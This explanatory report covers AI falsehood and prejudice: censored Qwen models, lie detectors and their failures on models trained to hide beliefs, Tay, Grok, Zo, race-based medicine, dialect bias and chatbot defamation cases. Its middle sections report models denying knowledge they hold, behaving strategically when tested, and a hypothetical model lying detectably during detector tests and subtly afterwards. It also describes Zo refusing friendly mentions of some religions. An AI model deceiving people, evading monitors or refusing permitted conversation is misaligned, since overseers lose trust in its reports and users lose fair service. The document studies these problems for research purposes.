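
### Models that censor what they have learned

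Casademunt and colleagues did something similar with political falsehoods. Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse to answer questions about these topics or change the subject, but sometimes they state falsehoods.

The researchers tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 90 questions about 12 such subjects, asking each question ten times. They graded the answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from an OpenAI model's answers and checked with a Google model. When asked how government policy had affected Uyghur culture, Qwen3 usually gave false information but occasionally gave the facts, so ignorance doesn't explain the false answers. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly, so the results don't show how often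 it makes false statements about Chinese politics in general.

The Qwen models were also good at recognising their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's, both Qwen models judged its accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. Asking a model directly whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased worked less well. Qwen3-32B still did fairly well, though it more often reported errors in truthful answers. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

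MASK would probably miss these falsehoods because it treats a model's answer to a neutral question as the model's belief, and here even a neutral question usually gets the false answer. A model that has learned to repeat the same falsehood whenever someone asks would look honest but mistaken.

It is harder to say whether the Qwen models intend to deceive anyone. The people who set the rules and trained the models wanted to hide the facts, but the models may only have learned which replies to give. Whether the models intend to deceive doesn't matter under the definition by Evans and colleagues, as long as a benefit to the developer counts as a benefit to the speaker. Under Mahon's definition, there is good evidence that the models have the correct information, but it remains an open question whether a trained habit can be an intention.

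### Lie detectors

If a model's own answers are unreliable, its internal activity or written reasoning may still give a lie away. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. Two are probes, simple classifiers that read the activity inside the network:

- The Apollo probe reads the activity while the model gives its answer. Researchers train it on the differences between honest and deceptive prompts.
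- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activity as the model answers yes or no to the follow-up question "did you lie?".
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the subject, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning that the model wrote before answering.

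The researchers first tested the detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, using trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. Some prompts told the model to be honest, and others told it to lie or gave it a reason to. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

But a model that lies because it is instructed to in its prompt may differ from one that has learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something, starting from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One of the 13 treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine form "allée". When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then replies that it has no information.

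The table shows the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

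The judge reached 0.82 on the trained models. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, a detector that correctly classified 82 percent of lies and 82 percent of honest answers would catch 82 lies and wrongly flag 1,782 honest answers. More than 95 percent of the answers it flagged would be honest.

Training caused only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so these two detectors apparently can't detect that kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe stayed at 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that training caused its decline. The cutoff for calling an answer a lie also contributed to the drop. All three detectors still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance, so their readings contained some information that a fixed cutoff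 discarded.

### Why testing a detector already requires one

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they already know are lies. This requires showing that the model believes the opposite of what it said, which is what the detector is supposed to establish. In practice, a test can include only lies that some other method has identified. Lies that no current method can find are left out, so researchers don't learn that the detector would have missed them.

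Training a model to say false things doesn't necessarily make it lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but not if it has come to believe that the sky is green or has learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

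Asad and colleagues showed that a model trained to give false answers may not be lying when it gives them. They tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as about 85 percent likely to be true, on average, so a detector that found no lie in those answers might well have been right.

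Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by keeping only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. This gave them better evidence of lying, but it also gave an advantage to the judge, which reads the same reasoning. They acknowledge that the judge's score of 0.82 is partly due to this choice. They also checked whether the hidden beliefs affected new tasks. When the user's gender was relevant but nobody had asked about it, the models based on the newer Qwen assumed the trained gender 78 percent of the time, and those based on the older one 60 percent. These rates are higher than a memorised denial would produce, but they don't prove that the belief was present each time the model denied it.

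An earlier study reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the study's code set the cutoff for flagging an answer, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2 percent.

They conclude that detectors may be useful as one of several tools for auditing a model, but can't yet support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 percent chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". The scores support that conclusion, and so does the uncertainty about which answers are really lies.

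### What the probes respond to

A probe can also succeed on a test for the wrong reason. Von Klinski and colleagues had three open-weight models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the default assistant, and tested eight probes from earlier research.

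At first, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where 1 means that a probe always ranks the true answer as more truthful than the false one and 0.5 is chance. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed the standard prompt, so a probe could score well just by telling the prompts apart. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, several scores fell sharply. The Did-You-Lie probe dropped from 0.90 to 0.33, so it now usually ranked the false answer as more truthful.

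One cause seems to be that the earlier probes had learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which often goes together with telling the truth in their training data. In a separate test, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. Nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance.

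Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions with prompts requiring a wrong answer. On Llama, it scored about 0.98 with both separate and shared prompts. They expect that other misleading patterns remain. On Gemma 4, for example, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 when true and false answers shared a character prompt.

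Lies about what a model knows are especially hard to detect. Al Zami and colleagues studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it does. Saying "I do not know the answer" is usually the honest alternative to guessing, but here it can be a lie, with the same wording an honest model uses when it doesn't know.

Al Zami and colleagues evaluated six detectors meant to catch lies by AI models, and found that several mostly reacted to the wording of a denial, whether or not it was true. To get around this, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on questions it could answer with its activity on questions nobody could answer, and wrote the same denial after both. The resulting detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. With cutoffs strict enough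 to flag only 1 percent of honest answers, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

### Models that suspect a test

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Cooney and colleagues cite research in which advanced models behaved strategically during evaluations.

This suspicion could distort a measured lie rate in either direction. A model that expects someone to check its answers may be more honest than it would be with an ordinary user, so the test would undercount lies. It may also treat the situation as fiction and say what fits the story, so the test would count statements as lies even though they were not meant to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues tried to limit the second problem by leaving out obvious role-play and stock names such as "John Doe", but the models they tested were much weaker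 than those of late 2026.

It would help to compare a model's answers when its reasoning mentions a test with its answers when it doesn't. But not mentioning a test is weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. The findings on censored Qwen models are less open to this doubt, because the researchers asked plain questions that a user might ask.

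Cooney and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model could recognise when a lie detector is being tested, lie in an easily detectable way during the test, and use subtler methods afterwards. They know of no study that has examined this. The judge that did best in their comparison also depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning in a form others can read. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models to warn that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

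## How learned prejudice differs from falsehood

A lie, a fabrication or a repeated falsehood contains a statement that someone could in principle check, while learned prejudice often does not. People confuse prejudice with falsehood partly because the two often occur together. When Microsoft's Tay denied the Holocaust, it made a false statement about history and also demeaned Jews.

### Tay's sixteen hours

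Microsoft designed Tay to write like a 19-year-old American woman. It could answer messages on Twitter and caption photos, and it adapted to the people who wrote to it. Microsoft had prepared for some sensitive subjects, so questions about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014, got harmless stock replies.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours before Microsoft suspended the account. Many of the offensive tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which let users dictate sentences for Tay to post. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether staff built this function in or Tay picked it up. Either way, these tweets are weak evidence of what Tay had learned, because the function would have repeated a user's sentence whether or not it was offensive.

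Other tweets by Tay are harder to dismiss. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied, "It was made up". Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, describes a user who wrote that Jews "prolly" carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, but admitted not really knowing. Tay soon posted the claim without the doubt. It also called feminism a disease, yet told another user "i love feminism now". Contradictions like this fit a system with a settled attitude less well than one that reuses different people's sentences, as XiaoIce did. But Microsoft did not disclose how Tay chose its replies, so outsiders can't trace any of them to a source.

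Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised two days after the launch. He wrote that the company had filtered Tay's material and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but had overlooked a weakness that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited. Critics put more of the blame on Microsoft. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that Tay was imitating deliberately offensive users and that Microsoft had given it no understanding of inappropriate behaviour. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* also mentions criticism that Tay's creators failed to anticipate the takeover. Both accounts can be true, because the attackers chose the content, but a system that learns from strangers in public needs some way to reject offensive material.

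In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which avoided sensitive subjects much more strictly. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in 2018 that Zo refused to engage when a user mentioned the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even in a friendly way, but would discuss Christianity. Muslim and Jewish users who mentioned their religion therefore got worse service than Christians, although a refusal contains no false statement. The blocks also sometimes failed, as in 2017, when Zo told a BuzzFeed reporter during a conversation about healthcare that the Quran was violent. Microsoft closed Zo's last channels in 2019.

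### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to X users with antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported that xAI was deleting posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

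Outsiders first suspected either Grok's published instructions or the model itself. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) pointed to the new instruction about politically incorrect claims, and thought that Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed too. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that the cause was an early release of the next model, Grok 4. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her as saying that a fix would probably require retraining.

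xAI gave a different explanation at the end of that week. It said that an update had introduced outdated code, which stayed active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reported. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced the part of the statement that identified three lines of instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, Grok therefore reinforced whatever leanings a thread already contained, including hate speech.

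xAI said it had found these lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. That is a sensible method, but xAI published no results. It had also started to filter hate speech, so the end of the posts doesn't show which change stopped them.

Even if xAI is right, its explanation is incomplete. An instruction to match the tone of a post doesn't mention Hitler. The model could follow it only because it had learned from its training text what antisemitic abuse looks like. The table shows what likely contributed to each of the two cases.

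| Source | Tay | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Sentences for it to repeat, and probably claims that it reused later | Hostile posts in a thread, whose tone it matched |
| Training data | Unknown | The language and ideas of antisemitism |
| Instructions | Stock replies on a few subjects, which evidently did not cover the Holocaust | By xAI's account, the three lines about giving offence, tone and engagement |

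Tay may have carried what one user taught it into conversations with others, but nothing in xAI's account suggests that Grok did. Grok reacted to the posts it was given, so changing its instructions could plausibly stop the behaviour, although the model would still be able to produce such text.

### Two categories of harm

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind drew up an influential list of the risks of language models in 2021. They sorted 21 risks into six areas. Discrimination, exclusion and toxic language form one area, misinformation is in another, and disinformation falls under a third, malicious use.

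They separated discrimination from misinformation mainly by cause. In their account, discrimination arises when a model accurately reflects how people write, including unjust and abusive patterns, while misinformation arises when it gives a high probability to false or misleading statements. Training a model to predict human text more accurately would therefore not help with discrimination, because even a perfect predictor would insult people about as often as the writers of that text did.

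The two harms also differ in other ways that matter to anyone trying to find or repair them.

| | False statement | Learned prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The statement doesn't match the facts | The system demeans people or treats them worse because of their group |
| Who is hurt | Mostly those who believe it, and anyone it is about | Members of the group, who may never have used the chatbot |
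| What reveals it | One answer and a reliable source | One answer for an open insult, but a comparison of many answers for unequal treatment |
| Whether a fact-check finds it | Usually, if a reliable source exists | Only if the prejudice appears as a false claim |
| What repairs it | Better information, or abstention | Equal treatment of people whose cases differ only in their group |

There is nothing wrong with a chatbot suggesting that a user apply for work as a cook. The suggestion becomes evidence of prejudice if the chatbot suggests work as a psychologist to people who send the same message in a more prestigious dialect. A tester therefore has to send many pairs of messages that differ only in a sign of group membership.

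Random variation complicates such tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which a clinical AI system changed its decision in 8.7 percent of cases when researchers ran the same prompt again. If changing a patient's race also changed about 9 percent of the decisions, that would not be evidence of prejudice unless most of the changes went against the same group.

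### Testing the line

The wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for the researcher Adam Kalai are a clear case of falsehood without prejudice. They had nothing to do with any group, and anyone who knew his birthday could correct them.

A chatbot can show prejudice by citing a true statistic. A landlord might ask a chatbot to summarise a rental application and get, along with the applicant's income and references, an accurate crime rate for the applicant's ethnic group. A fact-checker would find no error, but the statistic demeans the applicant, who has given no reason for anyone to bring up crime. It can also do harm without misleading the landlord, who could understand that an average is weak evidence about one person and still turn the applicant down. The fault is therefore more than paltering (misleading with true statements), though one could argue that the statistic implies this applicant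 is dangerous. To find the fault, a tester would have to check whether the chatbot also adds crime rates when it summarises applications from other groups.

False statements can also form a pattern of discrimination. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions after reading a short description of the user. All three were less accurate when the description suggested little education, weak English or an origin outside the United States. Fact-checking would catch each wrong answer but miss the pattern, because it wouldn't show that someone else had received the right answer.

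### Race-based medicine

Race-based medicine is both false and prejudiced. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. Physicians wrote the questions based on discredited formulas and on myths that some medical trainees believe. Two physicians checked each of the 180 answers, and a third settled disagreements.

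All four chatbots gave at least some answers with debunked claims about race, but the results varied a great deal by subject:

- **Brain size.** All the chatbots correctly answered that white people do not have larger brains than Black people.
- **Skin.** All the chatbots gave false information about differences in thickness between Black and white skin.
- **Pain.** GPT-4 was right every time, while Claude sometimes described biological differences in pain threshold that don't exist.
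- **Lungs.** The chatbots gave race-based answers only when the question mentioned race. GPT-4 once wrote that normal values were 10 to 15 percent lower for Black people.
- **Kidneys.** ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended a race-based formula even when the question didn't mention race.

Omiye and colleagues suggest that human ratings in post-training may have corrected the chatbots' answers about well-known racist myths. That would explain why the chatbots did well on questions about brain size and badly on questions about skin, but the developers had not disclosed enough about their training to confirm it. The researchers also noticed that the chatbots sometimes made up equations for kidney and lung function, so a single answer could combine fabrication with an old prejudice.

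The kidney formula shows how such a prejudice can do harm. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with age and sex. A standard equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. With the multiplier, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be 18 gets 20.9 and does not yet qualify. A 2021 version of the equation dropped race.

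Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, tested whether models still apply such a multiplier when nobody asks about race-based formulas. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients, asked three models to estimate each one's kidney function, and fitted the answers to an equation of the same form as the medical one:

estimate = μ × (creatinine terms) × γ^age × δ (if female) × ε (if Black)

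Here μ is a constant, γ and δ measure the effects of age and sex, and ε is the hidden race multiplier. If a model ignored race, ε would be 1.

| Model or formula | Race multiplier | Estimate for the patient above |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

In Omiye and colleagues' test, a knowledgeable reader could spot a false sentence about race. In this test, the model gave only a number, and the researchers could see the prejudice only by comparing thousands of answers. These models are all old, but even then Gemini almost entirely avoided the error.

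Tests of newer models on other medical tasks are more reassuring. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on descriptions of patients in pain, including 50 cases written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex, stating them in some prompts and implying them only through the name in others. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests, and all differences in rated pain were smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results on opioids are less conclusive, since a smaller study with four of the models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Responses varied far more between models than by race or sex. The same white male patient received the high dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

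*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy at text-based diagnosis, but a few in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were four out of 108 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5 percent significance level. Neither study repeated Omiye and colleagues' questions, so it is unclear whether current chatbots still spread the myths about skin and lungs.

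### Judgements that shift with dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case of prejudice without falsehood in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their prompts used written texts instead and never mentioned race. One set of texts contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

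The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of different adjectives as the next word. For the paired texts, one can score an adjective's association with the dialect as the average of:

log [ P(adjective | African American English text) ÷ P(adjective | standard text) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the dialect version and 1 percent after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A model unaffected by dialect would average zero.

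The study covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For the three older models, the five adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five adjectives Americans chose to describe African Americans in surveys in 1933 and 1951. The answers were much more positive when the researchers asked about African Americans openly. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every leading adjective was positive in the open test and negative in the dialect test.

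Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted the defendant in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

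These figures don't predict what would happen in a real court, where a model would have evidence about the crime. The experiment isolates prejudice well because it gives the models no such evidence, and a tweet about bad dreams can't justify any verdict. Without facts about the crime, neither verdict is true or false, so a fact-checker would have nothing to check. The models did not react in the same way to Appalachian English or to texts with random errors, so a general bias against nonstandard English doesn't explain the result.

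In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) repeated the comparison with 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He asked the models yes-or-no questions about short texts with the same content in both dialects. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

| Question | Average change | Models that changed in this direction |
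|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The largest gap is also the easiest to defend, because many employers do consider the dialect unprofessional and a model might be reflecting that convention accurately. That doesn't justify rating the same person as less intelligent, or the same message as more toxic. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, but models from nine organisations gave similar results, so one company's training is unlikely to be the cause.

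Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the paired tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The rating gaps between the dialects generally grew when a model was given both versions at once. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference grew by about 52 percent on average. Tests of one text at a time can therefore underestimate the problem. This matters for hiring, where a model may rank applicants against each other.

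### Whether prejudice is a kind of false belief

The psychologist Gordon Allport defined ethnic prejudice in 1954 as an antipathy based on a "faulty and inflexible generalization". If the faulty generalisation causes the harm, then prejudice is just a kind of false belief, and a chatbot with the right facts would treat people fairly. Some evidence from medicine supports this view. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who held them rated a Black patient's pain lower.

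This argument works fairly well for race-based medicine, where the unequal treatment follows from a mistaken formula or myth, but less well for open hostility. A slur expresses contempt, and refuting a claim about the group would not make the slur acceptable. Allport's definition of prejudice requires antipathy as well as a faulty generalisation.

An accurate generalisation can also lead to unfair treatment. Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence that speakers of African American English earn less than comparable speakers of standard English. A model that used dialect to predict people's jobs might therefore be right on average. If an employer used those predictions to choose staff, past discrimination would reduce the chances of new applicants. Defenders of the false-belief view can reply that the mistake lies in applying an average to an individual, but an estimate such as "this person has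 a 10 percent chance of holding a senior job" can be well calibrated and still be an unfair reason to reject someone. The philosopher Rima Basu has argued that a racist belief can wrong a person even if the evidence supports it.

Language models also provide a direct test of whether prejudice comes from false beliefs. If it did, a model that gave the right answers about a group should treat its members equally. GPT-4 described African Americans positively when asked, but judged their dialect negatively. Under the definition that Ren and colleagues used for their honesty benchmark, a model has a belief only if its answers to related questions are consistent. GPT-4's answers conflict, so under this definition the negative associations don't count as its real beliefs, with the positive answers as a pretence.

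Psychologists have a similar debate about people. Tests of implicit bias measure how quickly someone associates a group with good or bad words, and researchers long interpreted the results as hidden attitudes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a newer view, in which these associations reflect how often people encounter the ideas together. On this view, a model can accurately record which words people put together and still use that record to treat someone unfairly. False beliefs would then be one of several sources of prejudice, and correcting them would be only a partial remedy.

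### What has reduced prejudice

Post-training has worked best against open prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They scored how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging texts in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

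The small improvement on dialect could be due to chance. The two models also differ in ways other than human feedback, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback caused the larger change. Larger models showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more hidden prejudice.

Later studies have mostly found the same gap. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which post-training suppressed open stereotyping but left the underlying associations intact. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), when questions lacked the information needed to settle the answer, all eight open-weight models showed more bias if a person's group was implied than if it was named. The difference shrank sharply when the questions included that information. People who use a model to judge others can therefore reduce the risk of bias by giving it the relevant evidence.

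Kondapally and colleagues dispute part of this account. When they told the models which dialect a tweet was in, the bias in side-by-side comparisons often grew, so open prejudice had not gone away. But Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group. Developers may well have trained models to describe a group respectfully without removing their bias against its dialect.

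Training seems to best reduce the forms of prejudice that people test most often. In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, the reverse of what studies of human employers have found. He suspects that developers overcorrected because hiring tests with names are well known. Most of the models still rated people with Black names as more aggressive and less self-disciplined, by small margins of about 1 and 6 percentage points.

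Developers can also train models directly for equal treatment. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give the dialect versions of tweets the same scores it had given the standard English versions. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the 12 traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it shrank for four and grew for eight. An instruction to be fair sometimes worked better, but its effect depended heavily on the wording and varied between runs.

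Reasoning before answering is more promising for some models. Apsel and Jones used a test in which a model assigns words to one of two groups, for example "career" words to a man's or a woman's name. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
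| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude figures compare one model with reasoning switched on and off, but the GPT figures compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the GPT drop. Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations with words unrelated to social groups. The models therefore seem to correct themselves when they detect a stereotype, which may not help when grammar is the only clue to a person's group.

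Some attempts to prevent offensive content create unequal treatment, as Zo's blocks did. Haq and Saldías asked two open-weight models to complete more than 2,000 sentences on sensitive subjects. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the request was written in African American English instead, they almost never refused, but their answers on politics and religion had a more negative tone. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

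Part of the problem comes from the tools developers use to train models. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from training text, leaving it in 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major collections. They also cite a study in which reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during post-training, often rated standard English higher than the dialect. More training with such a reward model could make a chatbot more polite about African Americans while still teaching it to mark down the way many of them write.

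## Who is misled and who is liable

A false statement does most of its harm when someone believes it, unlike prejudice, which can hurt people even when nobody believes anything false. Whether readers notice a chatbot's errors also matters in court, because people who sue over a false statement may have to show that a reasonable reader could have taken it as fact.

### Whether people notice

In a 2026 review of research on AI advisers, Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance. According to a summary by the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), scepticism means recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification means checking it against other sources, and reliance means using it in a decision. One doesn't always lead to the next. For example, a user may doubt an answer but act on it anyway because checking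 takes too long.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 participants to rate the accuracy of answers that were either genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination. Some participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. On average, participants rated genuine answers as the most accurate and those with major hallucinations as the least accurate. The warning made them better at detecting hallucinations and did not significantly lower their ratings of genuine answers.

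But people who have to rate accuracy are already looking for errors, and ordinary users mostly aren't. In another experiment, 508 people got information from a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer that the chatbot's training data were uncertain made no significant difference to how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their prior attitudes mattered more. The two results are compatible, because the first experiment measured whether people could tell true answers from false ones, and the second measured general trust.

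In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers attribute this to the conversational style weakening people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on what appears to be the same study, says that 477 adults took part and the false advice was about health. Checking the facts protected people, but only about half did so. Those who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the benefit of checking could be smaller than it looks.

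Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, also found that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools, and that a warm tone made them more likely to agree with wrong answers. Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers, while others never did. Adding links to sources gives some protection to users who check now and then but none to those who never check, so the overall share of answers checked doesn't show how many users are protected.

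### Defamation without an author

A false answer can also harm someone who never used the chatbot. The traditional legal remedy is a claim for defamation, a false statement to other people that damages someone's reputation. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge writes that a plaintiff there must show that the statement was defamatory and referred to the plaintiff, that someone else received it and could understand it as defamatory, and that it caused injury.

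Public figures in the United States must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, it doesn't require ill will. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1964, and plaintiffs need clear and convincing evidence to meet it, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

The rule works reasonably well for newspapers, because lawyers can question the reporter and editor about what they knew. When a chatbot falsely says someone committed a crime, nobody at the company chose the words, and usually nobody there sees them before the user does. The plaintiff must still prove the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. Evidence that the model had the correct information might support calling its answer a lie, but it presumably wouldn't be enough, since the model isn't one of those people.

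Every developer knows that its chatbot makes mistakes, but that doesn't mean it knows that a particular answer is false. If 5 percent of a chatbot's answers about people contain a false claim, the developer can be sure that a million such answers include about 50,000 with false claims, but any given answer is probably accurate. Once someone tells the developer that the chatbot keeps inventing crimes for a particular person, the developer has reason to suspect that the error rate for questions about that person is far above 5 percent.

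The table lists three defamation cases and one about a customer's refund. Two have ended in a ruling on the merits, and the allegations in the other two remain unproven.

| Case | The disputed statement | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host stood accused of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Google's AI products accused an activist of sexual assault and other crimes | Allegations, which a judge refused to dismiss in July 2026 |
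| *Keene v. Google* | Google's AI summaries said an author was serving a life sentence | Allegations, most of which a judge let proceed in September 2026 |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | An airline's chatbot promised a discount after travel | Ruling against the airline, February 2024 |

### Walters v. OpenAI

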